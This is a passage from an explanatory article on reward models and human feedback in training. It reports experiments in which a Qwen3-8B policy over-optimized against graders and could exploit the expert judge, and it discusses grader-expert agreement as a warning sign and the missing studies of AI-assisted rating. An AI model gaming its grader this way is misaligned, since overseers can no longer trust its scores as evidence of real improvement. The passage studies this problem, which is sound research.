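To see what the updates contributed, Ye and Benton restarted the training of Qwen3-8B with graders saved from different rounds. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the starting policy's, but after several hundred steps of training, the later graders agreed with the expert more than the first one did. Training with the second-round or third-round grader recovered the full gain. Training with the first-round grader, which had learned only from the starting policy's outputs, did not.

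Written feedback also seemed to make the grader more robust. When Ye and Benton trained another version on the same number of expert scores without the critiques, the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps of every update. A grader trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. But the critiques may not explain the whole advantage. The graders trained on them wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, while the score-only version produced a number directly and so used less computation on each output.

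In Ye and Benton's experiments, targeting the expert's critiques at particular outputs didn't produce a better grader than choosing outputs at random. They tried targeting the outputs on which the grader's scores varied most and those on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. They tested this only for graders that they updated through the prompt, which has room for just 5 to 10 full critiques. The result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence for targeting human labels when a reward model trains on thousands of corrections.

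Agreement between the grader and the expert was a useful but imperfect warning sign. It fell during training, and faster for graders that were easy to exploit. But the expert's scores sometimes dropped while the grader's scores still correlated positively with them. An estimate of progress based on this agreement usually predicted improvement even when the outputs were getting worse, possibly because a policy can suddenly become incoherent or start writing far too much, which gradual trends don't predict.

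The final results also depend on the expert's judgement. The same model supplied the critiques and measured success, so a policy that learned to exploit its weaknesses would appear to have improved. Its repeated scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points, but they still reflected one judge's preferences rather than the disagreement among a group of human experts. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice on two tasks. The expert was also more capable than the policy, so the experiments provide little evidence about policies that no available expert can judge.

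### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons shows whether helping human raters with AI improves the policy. Researchers could test this by having people rate the same outputs with and without AI help, training a policy on each set of ratings and comparing the policies. The main studies of rater assistance discussed earlier, including those on CriticGPT and fact-checking, didn't train and compare policies this way. Published experiments that do are rare, if any exist.

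OpenAI's 2021 book-summarization project comes closest to testing whether AI-assisted feedback produces better models. Its raters often relied on the model's own summaries instead of the book, and the researchers trained the policy on their judgements. But the project had no comparison group of raters who read the full text, so it can't show whether the help made the feedback better or worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* combined human and AI work on the same comparisons and reported better reward models, but that result doesn't show whether models trained with them are better.

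Developers have published little about what they do in practice. When OpenAI announced in 2024 that it would use models like CriticGPT in rating, it gave no comparison of policies trained with and without them. A 2025 textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models was unknown. It adds that many teams new to the method skip human data because of the cost and effort of collecting it.

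Cost may also explain why the experiment is hard to find. Each kind of assistance needs its own ratings and training runs, and runs on identical data can produce different policies. If people preferred the policy trained on assisted feedback 55% of the time, researchers would need about 800 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 52%, they would need about 4,900. They would also need trustworthy answers to check the outputs against, because raters who relied on an AI during training might accept the same mistakes when judging the finished policy.
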